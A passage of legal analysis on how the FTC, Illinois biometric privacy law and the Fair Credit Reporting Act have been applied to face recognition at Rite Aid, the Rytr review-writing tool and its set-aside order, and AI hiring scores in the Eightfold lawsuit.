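An internal Rite Aid presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". In its contract, the first vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid did not ask that vendor for test results or count false matches during its trial of the software. When it changed vendors, it again did not ask for evidence of accuracy.

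Rite Aid's rules required pictures to show an evenly lit face with a neutral expression and no glasses, but employees regularly enrolled blurry or badly lit ones. Rite Aid almost never verified that employees had completed the one to two hours of training its policy called for. The training materials mostly explained how to use the app and mentioned false matches briefly or not at all. Employees were supposed to call out a suspect's name before asking the person to leave, but by July 2020 most entries in the database had no name. Entries that had caused hundreds of false alerts stayed active.

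Many of these failures violated Rite Aid's own policies. That made the FTC's case easier, because the company could hardly argue that it had never thought of clear pictures or staff training, or that it considered them unreasonable.

### Applying the three elements

The FTC had to show a substantial injury, and some of what it described was humiliation, which the Unfairness Statement does not ordinarily count. But it also listed tangible harms, saying that employees kept people from buying medicine, searched them and called the police on them. It did not say how many people suffered each of these harms or put a dollar value on them. A judge would probably have accepted the searches and the blocked medicine purchases as substantial, but might have disregarded the humiliation.

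The injury also had to be one that customers could not reasonably avoid. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it. A sign at the door would not have solved the problem, because customers could not have known that they resembled someone in the database.

The FTC addressed the last element in a single sentence, which said that the benefits did not outweigh the harms. The FTC challenged the use of face recognition without reasonable safeguards, so the relevant benefit was whatever Rite Aid saved by skipping them. Arguing that catching shoplifters keeps prices down and stores open would not have answered that charge, since testing and better pictures would also have made the system better at finding thieves. The FTC would have had a harder case if testing had shown that no affordable safeguard could make the system accurate, because the only remedy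 would then have been to turn it off. The FTC would have had to weigh the harm against all the theft the system prevented.

Rite Aid could also have argued that it lacked notice, because the FTC published its policy statement on biometric information in May 2023, almost three years after the company stopped using the software. *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds that the FTC's conclusions appear to be based on the factors in that statement. But under the Third Circuit's reasoning in the Wyndham case, Rite Aid needed only fair notice of the statute, and its vendors' warnings and customers' complaints made the harm easy to foresee.

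The delay was a more serious weakness. Section 13(b) lets the FTC go to court only when it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to. According to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*, Rite Aid said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier. The FTC alleged that the company had stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent, and that it could easily start again.

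No court ruled on any of these points. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, and it settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

### What the order required

The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or on its shopping websites for five years. Before the company can use any other biometric surveillance, such as voice recognition, or return to face recognition after the ban, it must meet a long list of conditions:

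- It must assess the risks in writing before using a system and every year afterwards.
- It must test the system under realistic conditions, on people who have agreed to take part, and measure whether error rates differ by race, sex, age or disability.
- It must train employees every year, including on people's tendency to trust a machine's answer.
- It must record whether each match was wrong and what employees did about it, and check the database monthly for pictures that have caused two or more errors.
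- It must generally tell people when it adds them to a database or takes harmful action against them because of a match, and must investigate their complaints.

Rite Aid may not use a system unless it has "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the results are likely to be accurate. Many of these terms are specific enough for a judge to check, as the Eleventh Circuit required in LabMD's case.

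Rite Aid paid no fine, as Mayer Brown (2023) notes, although the FTC also accused it of violating a 2010 data security order. That order required the company to ensure that its service providers protected customers' personal information. It did not cover the accuracy of face recognition.

### Deleting the models as well as the pictures

Rite Aid also had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had used for face recognition, along with any "data, models, or algorithms" derived from them in whole or in part. A model keeps what it learned from pictures after they are deleted, so a company that had to delete only the pictures could go on using or selling a product built with them. Lawyers call this deletion requirement algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making a wrongdoer give up its profits.

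In 2019 the FTC ordered the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms it had derived from Facebook users' data. In 2021 the agency settled with Everalbum, a photo app developer it accused of deceiving users about face recognition and about keeping the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed from pictures used without consent. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, considered this deletion requirement just as significant as the requirement to get consent in future.

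In those cases, the FTC objected to how the companies had obtained or kept the data. Its unfairness charge against Rite Aid was about careless use, so the link between the violation and the deletion was weaker. The FTC might have had to defend that link if Rite Aid had fought the order.

The remedy is also hard to apply to companies that are not part of the settlement. Rite Aid had to tell its vendors to delete the material and ask them for written confirmation, but the order did not bind the vendors. Companies outside a settlement sometimes delete the material anyway. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. After the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, Clarifai deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC had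 not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

Read literally, the words "in whole or in part" could be extremely expensive for the developer of a general-purpose model. If it had trained the model on billions of lawful documents and a few thousand that it should not have used, it would have to destroy the entire model. Since the FTC has promised to consider the burdens of a remedy, the developer would have a strong argument for a narrower order, such as retraining the next version without the improperly used documents.

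### Illinois requires consent

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) regulates the collection of biometric data, whether or not anyone later misuses it. Lawmakers reasoned that a person can change a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint or a face. The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry, but not ordinary photographs.

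Before a private company collects biometric data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data. Anyone whose rights it violates can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Plaintiffs can recover their actual losses instead if those are larger, and the company may have to pay their legal fees.

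Plaintiffs suing under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act do not have to prove that they lost anything, because the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that a violation of the act is itself the injury. The dispute in LabMD's case over whether a leak had hurt anyone would therefore not arise under the act. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023) cites a Reuters count of nearly 2,000 lawsuits under the act between 2017 and early 2023.

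### A $17 billion claim over fingerprints

The act did not specify whether a company that scans the same finger every day commits one violation or hundreds. The question reached the Illinois Supreme Court in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, whose employees had to scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use company computers. According to Justia's case summary, *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc*, the company did not ask for the plaintiff's consent until 2018, ten years after the act took effect. White Castle argued that she had sued too late because her claim had arisen with the first scan in 2008.

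In February 2023 the court ruled against White Castle by four votes to three, holding that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission to an outside company. Business Law Today's *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders* reports that White Castle had warned that damages for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per worker, or roughly 360 violations each at the $5,000 rate. The warning did not change the majority's reading of the act, but the majority "respectfully suggested" that lawmakers address the size of the awards.

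The Illinois General Assembly did so in 2024. Under its *Public Act 103-0769*, a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, and the person can recover at most once. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. For White Castle's 9,500 workers, fixed damages for collection would be at most $47.5 million, and sending the scans to its vendor could double that. The amendment also lets companies obtain consent by electronic signature.

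The federal Seventh Circuit held in April 2026 that the new limit also covered lawsuits already filed, because the amendment changed only the damages and not what counts as a violation, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). One worker in the case had claimed $7.5 million for 1,500 alleged scans, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*. His claim for fixed damages on those scans fell to at most $5,000. The Illinois Supreme Court could still decide otherwise, because the federal judges were predicting how Illinois courts would rule.

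### What each law leaves out

If Rite Aid had scanned shoppers' faces in Illinois without written releases, it would have violated the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act as soon as the scanning began. A shoplifter whom the software correctly identified could have claimed the same fixed damages as an 11-year-old girl whom it confused with someone else. In practice, the act makes a secret watchlist illegal, because the store would need a signature from everyone who walked in, including suspected shoplifters.

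But the act does not require a company to test its software, set standards for pictures or train employees. A store could collect every signature and still use a very inaccurate system without violating the act. The act also exempts government agencies, their contractors and many financial institutions, and it may not cover the company that built the technology. The Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023) describes a ruling that Apple did not possess its users' face and fingerprint data, because the data stayed on the users' own devices.

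The Illinois act would probably have helped few of Rite Aid's customers, since most of the stores with face recognition were in and around cities in other states, such as New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. Section 5 covered all of the customers, but the FTC filed its case eleven years after Rite Aid began using the technology, and the settlement brought no money to people whom employees had searched or ejected. The FTC can act before an injury occurs only if it learns that a company is using a dangerous system, and Rite Aid had told its employees not to talk about its face recognition. Secrecy also makes it harder to bring a private lawsuit in Illinois.

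Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted for the Rite Aid case, urged legislators who wanted stronger protections against biometric surveillance to write them into law, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Companies Deploying Facial Recognition Continue to Be Watched*.

### Face recognition cases since Rite Aid

In EPIC's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* (2023), the privacy group's litigation director, John Davisson, called the case "hopefully just the beginning of a trend". No FTC case from 2025 or 2026 appears to have treated a company's failure to control an AI system's errors as unfair, as the Rite Aid case did.

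The agency has instead relied on deception claims. Its 2026 case against OkCupid was about the company sharing users' data despite its privacy promises, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". In cases like these, the FTC can compare what a company said with what it did, which would have been difficult with Rite Aid because it had kept quiet about its cameras.

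Private plaintiffs are also trying to use broad state laws against face recognition. Amazon and its subsidiary Ring face a lawsuit over Familiar Faces, a feature that recognizes visitors on home security cameras. The companies argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that the system processed their own faces, and that plaintiffs cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorize (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). The Third Circuit rejected a related argument from Wyndham about federal privacy laws, but its decision does not bind judges interpreting a state's consumer protection act.

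## Rytr's review-writing tool and the rule against fake reviews

In the Rite Aid case, the company's own employees had mistreated its customers. In September 2024 the FTC went further and used Section 5 against a company, Rytr, for what its customers might do to strangers. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews, and the FTC held it responsible for the fake ones that subscribers could post. Rytr settled, but the commissioners threw out the settlement in December 2025, after the FTC's leadership had changed.

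Rytr offered more than 40 tools for writing things such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". A customer typed in a product name or a few keywords, chose a tone, a language and a level of "creativity", and received up to three drafts. Subscribers paid $9 a month to generate up to 100,000 characters, or $29 a month for an unlimited amount, using any of the tools (Ferguson, 2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

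The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details the customer had never supplied, so anyone who posted one would almost certainly be posting a false review. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) repeats the FTC's figures that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. The 24 heaviest users therefore produced at least 240,000 drafts. The FTC did not identify any draft that anyone had posted.

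### Two charges against a toolmaker

The Rytr case was one of five that the FTC publicized together as Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". In the other four cases, the FTC accused companies of lying to their own customers, for instance by selling a chatbot called DoNotPay as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. All five commissioners voted for each of those four cases, but the vote on Rytr was three to two.

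Rytr had not lied to its customers about what the tool did, so the FTC based its deception charge on Rytr giving subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers. It also charged Rytr with unfairness, for offering a service likely to flood the market with fake reviews and hurt both shoppers and honest competitors.

The idea behind the deception charge dates from *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922). Winsted had falsely labeled its clothing as wool, but argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops that bought the clothing knew the truth. The Supreme Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. Courts later applied this reasoning to suppliers of mislabeled art, makers of punch boards that shops used to run illegal lotteries, and people who wrote false sales material for others to repeat, such as the organizers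 of pyramid schemes.

Rytr's tool was different because a customer could use it honestly. Ferguson argued that the supplier of such a product is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. His main example was *Waltham Watch*, in which a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a company, knew the company was using it to pass off other firms' clocks, and did nothing to stop it. Ferguson also compared the case with copyright law. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that people could use to copy television programs, because the machines also had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a maker of file-sharing software, because the company intended people to use its product for piracy.

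Ferguson conceded that the doctrine "becomes less coherent the closer one looks". Courts have sometimes treated the supplier as a deceiver in its own right and sometimes as an accomplice. Holyoak put more weight on whether the supplier had made a false statement itself, and she noted that Rytr's users chose the tone of each review and decided whether to post it. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* considered the charge unusual because the FTC typically brings it alongside a claim that somebody actually deceived consumers, and here it made no such claim.

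### Did the tool have an honest use?

The majority responded that the review feature had little or no legitimate use. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the case if this were true, so the dispute was largely factual.

The majority had a reasonable point. Reviews are useful because they report somebody's experience, and a program given only the words "dog shampoo" has no information about what happened to the reviewer's dog, so anything it writes about the dog is made up.

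Holyoak replied that the customer could correct the draft. She imagined a dog owner who reads a draft about reduced shedding, remembers that the shedding got worse, and writes a more informative review. She also asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it expected people to post them unread. Ferguson added that writing a short, thoughtful review is hard, and that on the majority's theory the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards would be breaking the law too.

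The pencil comparison goes too far, because a pencil doesn't make up the customer's experience. The majority also overstated its claim, since some people do want help wording an honest opinion. The stronger evidence was about the heaviest users. Nobody has 10,000 honest product experiences to report, and Rytr's own records showed which accounts had generated that many drafts. Holyoak acknowledged that some of the high-volume drafts would probably have been fake if anyone had used them.

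The FTC could have built a narrower case on those accounts. It had some of the drafts, since it quoted several, and it could have searched review sites for the same wording or demanded records from the subscribers. A few hundred matches would have shown that fake reviews written with the tool were reaching the public. Evidence that Rytr had noticed those accounts and kept serving them would have done much to meet Ferguson's knowledge requirement.

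### Weighing the review feature

On the unfairness charge, the FTC had to show that the feature caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. Consumer Reports (2024), the product-testing nonprofit, supported the settlement and considered the injury substantial and foreseeable. SIIA, a software industry group, called the harms speculative in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024). Any injury would have been hard for shoppers to avoid, because they usually cannot tell a fluent fake from a real review.

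The outcome depends heavily on how many drafts people posted. Suppose they posted one in ten of the 240,000 drafts, and each posted review led five shoppers to waste $10 each. Suppose also that the feature saved 50,000 honest customers $5 worth of time each. The injury would be $1.2 million and the benefit $250,000, so the feature would be unfair. If people had posted only one draft in a hundred, the injury would fall to $120,000 and the feature would be lawful. The FTC did not estimate the share of drafts that people posted.

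It also left out most of the benefits. Holyoak listed the time customers saved, the honest reviews people might not otherwise have written, and the convenience of a subscription without word limits. The majority had simply asserted that there were no legitimate benefits.

The FTC would have had an easier case if it had challenged the lack of a limit on reviews instead of the whole feature. If Rytr had capped each account at 20 reviews a month, people reviewing their own purchases would hardly have noticed, while a subscriber would have needed more than 40 years to generate 10,000. A fraudster could have opened more accounts, but that would have cost more and been more likely to attract attention. The FTC complained that the output was unlimited, yet it asked for a ban instead of a cap.

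The ban was also easy to get around. *The Growing AI Conundrum*, by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, points out that it did not affect Rytr's other tools. Someone who wanted a fake review could request one through another Rytr tool or use a general-purpose chatbot. Honest users could do the same, so removing the feature would have done little to hurt them or to protect shoppers.

### The settlement and its reversal

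Rytr had already withdrawn the feature when the FTC announced the case. The FTC's final order of December 2024 barred Rytr for twenty years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. It also required Rytr to keep records and report on its compliance. Rytr admitted no violation and paid nothing. The ban would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that writes reviews on request, as long as its developer did not promote it for that purpose.

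Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024) describes how three advocacy groups that supported the case asked for remedies that would make AI companies restrict their systems' output when a prompt is clearly meant to break the law. These remedies would have dealt with the misuse more directly than a ban on one feature, but a judge would have found "clearly" as hard to enforce as "reasonably designed" in LabMD's order.

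The dissenters worried more about the case's effect on other developers than about Rytr. Holyoak wrote that companies follow FTC settlements and change their behavior for fear of being next, even when a court would probably have rejected the agency's theory. Ferguson thought it was too early to regulate an industry whose potential nobody yet understood. He also raised a First Amendment concern, because Rytr's product helps people speak.

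Ferguson became chairman in 2025. That January, President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI, which led to the White House's AI Action Plan in July. The plan directed the FTC to review its final orders and, where appropriate, "modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the two commissioners voting, set aside the Rytr order with the company's consent.

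The reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follows the two dissents. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material itself, its tool had honest uses, and the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known of any illegal use. The commissioners treated the heavy users as the closest thing to evidence of knowledge, but noted that the FTC had never connected those users' drafts to a published review. On unfairness, they found too little evidence of likely injury and no real weighing of benefits. But their own account of the benefits was thin, because they wrote that consumers gain from new tools in general, which would be true of almost any product, including the tractors in *International Harvester*.

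The commissioners concluded that the order burdened innovation because it did not rest on a violation of the law. They did not claim that they could cancel a well-founded order merely because it was expensive for an AI company. They reopened the case because of the AI Action Plan, but by their reasoning the order would have been unjustified even without the plan. The order also placed only a modest direct burden on Rytr, which had already given up the feature before the order existed.

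The law firm Skadden could find only one or two other times in twenty years when the FTC had reopened and canceled a final order on its own initiative (*The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Setting aside the Rytr order was the agency's first step to carry out the AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. The commissioners did not go quite that far, because they accepted that a likely injury can be enough.

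They also cited no new facts about Rytr. Three commissioners had supported the same complaint in 2024, but neither of the two who voted in 2025 did. No court ruled on the theory, so a later majority could try it again.

### Naming the forbidden conduct in a rule

A month before it announced the Rytr case, the FTC finished a rule covering people who post or buy fake reviews. The commissioners approved it 5–0, according to Truth in Advertising, and the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on October 21, 2024. It bars businesses from writing, creating or selling a review by someone who doesn't exist, who never used the product, or whose experience the review misrepresents. Businesses may not buy such a review, or obtain one from their own staff or their staff's close relatives, if they knew or should have known it was false. They also may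 not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, or buy fake followers to look influential.

The FTC weighed the rule's costs and benefits before issuing it, so it does not have to weigh them again in each enforcement case. It estimated that if all 25.7 million affected small businesses spent an hour checking their compliance, the total cost would be about $861 million, but it expected most to spend nothing. The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC published the rule, so a shop that knowingly bought 100 fake reviews could in theory owe more than $5 million. Judges can set much lower amounts, and the FTC must prove that the business knew its conduct was unlawful or that the circumstances clearly implied it was.

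The FTC also gave businesses warning signs to look for in purchased reviews, such as reviews that arrive too soon after the sale, come in a sudden burst or describe the wrong product.

The rule against fake reviews would apply to a business that uses AI to write fake reviews of its own products. It is much less clear that the rule would apply to a toolmaker like Rytr, which sold its subscribers software and may not have "created" or "sold" their reviews. The rule also defines a consumer review as one that somebody has submitted and a website has published, so an unposted draft would not count. To use the rule against Rytr, the FTC would have had to find posted reviews, as the dissenters said it should have done in the case it brought.

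The FTC finished the rule 21 months after the first public notice, compared with nine years for the Credit Practices Rule. It had decades of cases about false testimonials to draw on, and most commenters supported the proposal. The FTC also used the comments to improve the rule. Trade associations warned that the early wording might ban satirical reviews, so the FTC limited the rule to material misrepresentations. Online shops and review platforms worried about liability for reviews that other people posted, so the FTC added an exemption for sites that merely host them.

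### The impersonation rule and the question of knowledge

The FTC had considered the liability of toolmakers in another rule, which bans impersonating a government agency or a business. According to Ferguson, the 2022 proposal would also have made it illegal to provide the means and instrumentalities for impersonation. Commenters objected that this would punish suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing. The FTC dropped the provision from the final rule in March 2024 and proposed a replacement that would cover a supplier only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use its goods or services for impersonation.

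In the spring of 2024, a careful lawyer for an AI developer would have concluded that the FTC required proof of knowledge before holding a toolmaker responsible. Six months later, the agency charged Rytr without alleging knowledge. Rytr probably still had fair notice under the Third Circuit's reasoning in the Wyndham case, but neither the older cases nor the FTC's own proposals indicated that a tool with honest uses was illegal.

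In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on the impersonation rule. Under a knowledge requirement like the one it proposed in 2024, a developer of voice-cloning software, for example, could be liable if it kept serving a customer after learning that he was posing as a bank. A developer that neither knew nor had reason to know of the fraud would not be liable.

Rules of this kind describe the forbidden conduct in advance, as a sector statute does, but they reach only the companies and practices that Section 5 already covers. Within constitutional limits, Congress could make a toolmaker liable without proof of knowledge, whereas the FTC would have to persuade a court that selling the tool was itself unfair or deceptive. But the FTC can amend a rule without waiting for Congress, as it has proposed to do for impersonation.

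### The turn to false claims about AI

When the FTC canceled the Rytr order, it promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or deceive people about what their AI can do. That same week, it warned companies about possible violations of the reviews rule, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the two steps as a shift in enforcement focus from the technology to the people who misuse it.

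Most of the FTC's AI cases since 2025 have been about advertising. In April 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tools could make any website comply with accessibility guidelines. In August the FTC finalized an order against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as accurate for ordinary writing. According to DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the company had trained the underlying model mainly on academic work. Workado paid nothing but must stop making unsupported claims.

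The largest sums have come from sellers of business opportunities. Air AI promised buyers large earnings from its conversational AI and accepted an $18 million judgment. FBA Machine guaranteed income from online shops that it said AI would help run. It accepted a $15.7 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because the defendants could not pay. According to DiResta, the sellers of the "Active Listening" advertising service were reselling email lists bought from data brokers. The service did not use AI to listen to anyone.

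These cases are easier to win than the one against Rytr, and they have bipartisan support, as the unanimous votes of 2024 showed. But several are familiar kinds of fraud with AI added to the sales pitch, and they do little to settle how Section 5 applies to AI systems that work as advertised. Skadden found no new cases against AI companies over what their products can do.

The victims in these cases had also bought the product and heard or read the false claim. Shoppers misled by a review written with Rytr's tool would never have dealt with Rytr. To protect them under its current approach, the FTC has to find the businesses that post or buy the reviews and enforce the rule against each one, unless it can show that the toolmaker knew.

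## Credit reporting law applied to AI hiring, tenant screening and chatbots

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to regulate companies that sell information about people to lenders, insurers and employers. Such a company owes duties on every report it sells, even if it does not know that a particular report is wrong or that a customer will misuse it. What the toolmaker knew, which divided the commissioners over Rytr, therefore matters much less. The harder question is usually whether the act covers the company.

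Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the Fair Credit Reporting Act, told the Senate about a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered their drinking, marital quarrels and reputations, and the company learned most of this by talking to their neighbors. Another lawmaker warned in 1970 that computers could reduce a person to "impersonal 'blips' and keypunch holes in a stolid and unthinking machine". Lawyers for job applicants now quote that speech against a company whose software scores résumés.

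### Who has duties under the act

The act depends on its definitions of "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency", which refer to each other. The U.S. Code defines a "consumer report" as a communication by a "consumer reporting agency" that bears on someone's creditworthiness, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". It must also be "used or expected to be used or collected in whole or in part" as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose that the act lists. Those purposes include renting an apartment.

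A consumer reporting agency is a person or company that, for fees or as a nonprofit cooperative, "regularly engages" in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". Credit bureaus such as Equifax and TransUnion clearly fit this definition, but a newspaper does not, because it doesn't publish articles to help anyone screen applicants. The act also excludes a report covering only the provider's own dealings with the person, so a landlord who tells another landlord that a tenant always paid late has not made a consumer report.

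A consumer reporting agency has four main duties:

- It must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy".
- It may supply reports only for the purposes that the act permits, and must check who its customers are and why they want the information.
- It must show people their files on request. If someone disputes an entry, it must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it cannot verify.
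- It must leave out most unfavorable information more than seven years old, other than criminal convictions.

The businesses that buy reports have duties too. A lender, landlord or employer that turns someone down because of a report must send an adverse action notice, which names the agency and explains the person's right to a free copy and to dispute errors. Employers must also tell the applicant in a separate document that they plan to get a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, they must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights.

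An employer that follows these steps may still reject someone for a poor reason. The act gives applicants a chance to find and correct mistakes, but it does not require the information to be relevant to the job.

### What a violation costs

A person harmed by a negligent violation can recover actual losses and legal fees. If the violation was willful, the person can instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a court can add punitive damages. The FTC shares enforcement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). For a knowing pattern of violations, the FTC can seek civil penalties of about $5,000 per violation, even if the company has never been under an order.

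The duty to be accurate is partly a standard, because a judge must decide which procedures were reasonable, but it does not require weighing harms against benefits, as an unfairness case does.

### Loose matches in tenant screening

RealPage, the tenant screening company that attached a false arrest record to Davone Jackson, paid $3 million in 2018 to settle an FTC case under the act. Its software searched criminal records for each rental applicant. According to the FTC, it required an exact match only on the last name. The first name, middle name or date of birth could be similar, so a conviction of Marta Lopez might appear in a report on Maria Lopez. The FTC alleged that RealPage had no procedures for checking whether these matches were accurate.

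The FTC needed to show only that RealPage's matching was unreasonable. Rite Aid made much the same mistake by relying on weak face matches, but in that case the FTC would have had to prove substantial injury in court, and it collected no penalty.

Renters have the right to dispute a report, but the correction often comes too late. An agency that takes 30 days to correct a conviction listed in error has complied with the act, but by then the landlord has probably rented the apartment to someone else.

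### Spokeo's profiles

The FTC's 2012 case against Spokeo tested whether the act covered a company that collected its information from the internet. Spokeo combined public records, social media and other sources into profiles that could show a person's address, age, marital status, hobbies, religion and photographs. The FTC alleged that from 2008 to 2010 Spokeo marketed the profiles to recruiters and human resources departments, inviting them to "Explore Beyond the Resume".

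In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use its site for hiring. The FTC considered this inadequate because Spokeo had done nothing to stop its existing recruiting customers from using the site that way. Spokeo paid $800,000 and agreed to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it sold consumer reports in the future.

An AI company that wants to stay outside the act can learn from the case that a disclaimer will not protect it if it has already advertised the use the disclaimer forbids and keeps selling to the same customers. But no court ruled on the FTC's theory, and Spokeo's advertising was unusually frank.

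### The suit against Eightfold

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a California company whose software ranks applicants for more than 100 customers, including Microsoft and PayPal. Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through a web address that included Eightfold's name. She did not get an interview. Bhaumik has more than ten years of experience in project management.

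The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) draws on Eightfold's own engineering posts to explain its Match Score. A language model first compares the job description with the applicant's experience. It can identify likely similarities in skills between, for example, a machine learning engineer at a finance startup and a data scientist at an insurer. The software then measures other features, such as how well the applicant's seniority fits, how likely the applicant is to join a company like the one hiring, and how closely the applicant resembles the hiring manager and people who have done the job well. It combines these features into a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Eightfold trained the software on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

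Kistler and Bhaumik argue that this score is a consumer report because it describes personal characteristics, employers buy it to decide whom to hire, and Eightfold assembles it partly from outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labeled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert". If Kistler and Bhaumik are right, Eightfold should have made employers certify that they had told applicants about the reports and obtained their permission. It should also have let applicants see and correct their information.

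The applicants do not have to prove that the software is biased, as the National Law Review points out. *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, is a discrimination suit by applicants against another hiring-software company. If a court in this case found willful violations against one million applicants, the statutory damages would be between $100 million and $1 billion. The applicants in this case are also suing under a similar California law that sets minimum damages of $10,000 per person, but that minimum does not apply to class actions.

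### Eightfold's defense

Eightfold moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that it makes software employers use internally to analyze information applicants have provided (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In its reply brief, the company added that it does not compile files on applicants from outside sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026)). As of October 1, the judge had not ruled (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026)).

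Part of the dispute is about where Eightfold gets its data. If it scores only the résumé the applicant sent the employer, it resembles a spreadsheet program an employer might use to sort candidates. If it adds information from elsewhere, it looks much more like a background check company. The applicants cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub as sources. Their claims that it also used Kistler's location data and browsing activity are weaker, because they make them only "upon information and belief". At this early stage, the privacy policy may be enough to allow the claim to proceed.

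The legal dispute is about who does the evaluating. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the judge in this case, considered software that Fannie Mae licensed to mortgage lenders. The software had wrongly treated a couple's earlier sale of their home as a foreclosure. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because the lender did the evaluating when it used the software and because Fannie Mae's purpose was to help lenders find out which loans Fannie Mae would buy.

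Eightfold can rely on the first of these reasons, but the second helps it less because Eightfold has no loans to buy, and it sells scores so that employers can choose among applicants. The applicants can also argue that a company that adds its own data does more than license a tool.

In October 2024 the CFPB published a circular that supported the applicants' reading. Under the circular, a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information if it collected consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers, or if it generated scores with data from public sources or other employers. The CFPB rescinded the circular in May 2025, as FindLaw notes. The applicants can still cite its reasoning, but no longer as the agency's position.

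Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* suggests vendors might also use the exclusion for a company's own "transactions or experiences" with a person. That defense seems weak for a score that depends on how millions of other people's careers turned out. Congress also wrote a narrow exemption for recruiters who interview a candidate's acquaintances and pass on what they learn to employers, but only if the candidate consents and can ask to see the information. Eightfold would have trouble using this exemption because the applicants claim they never consented.

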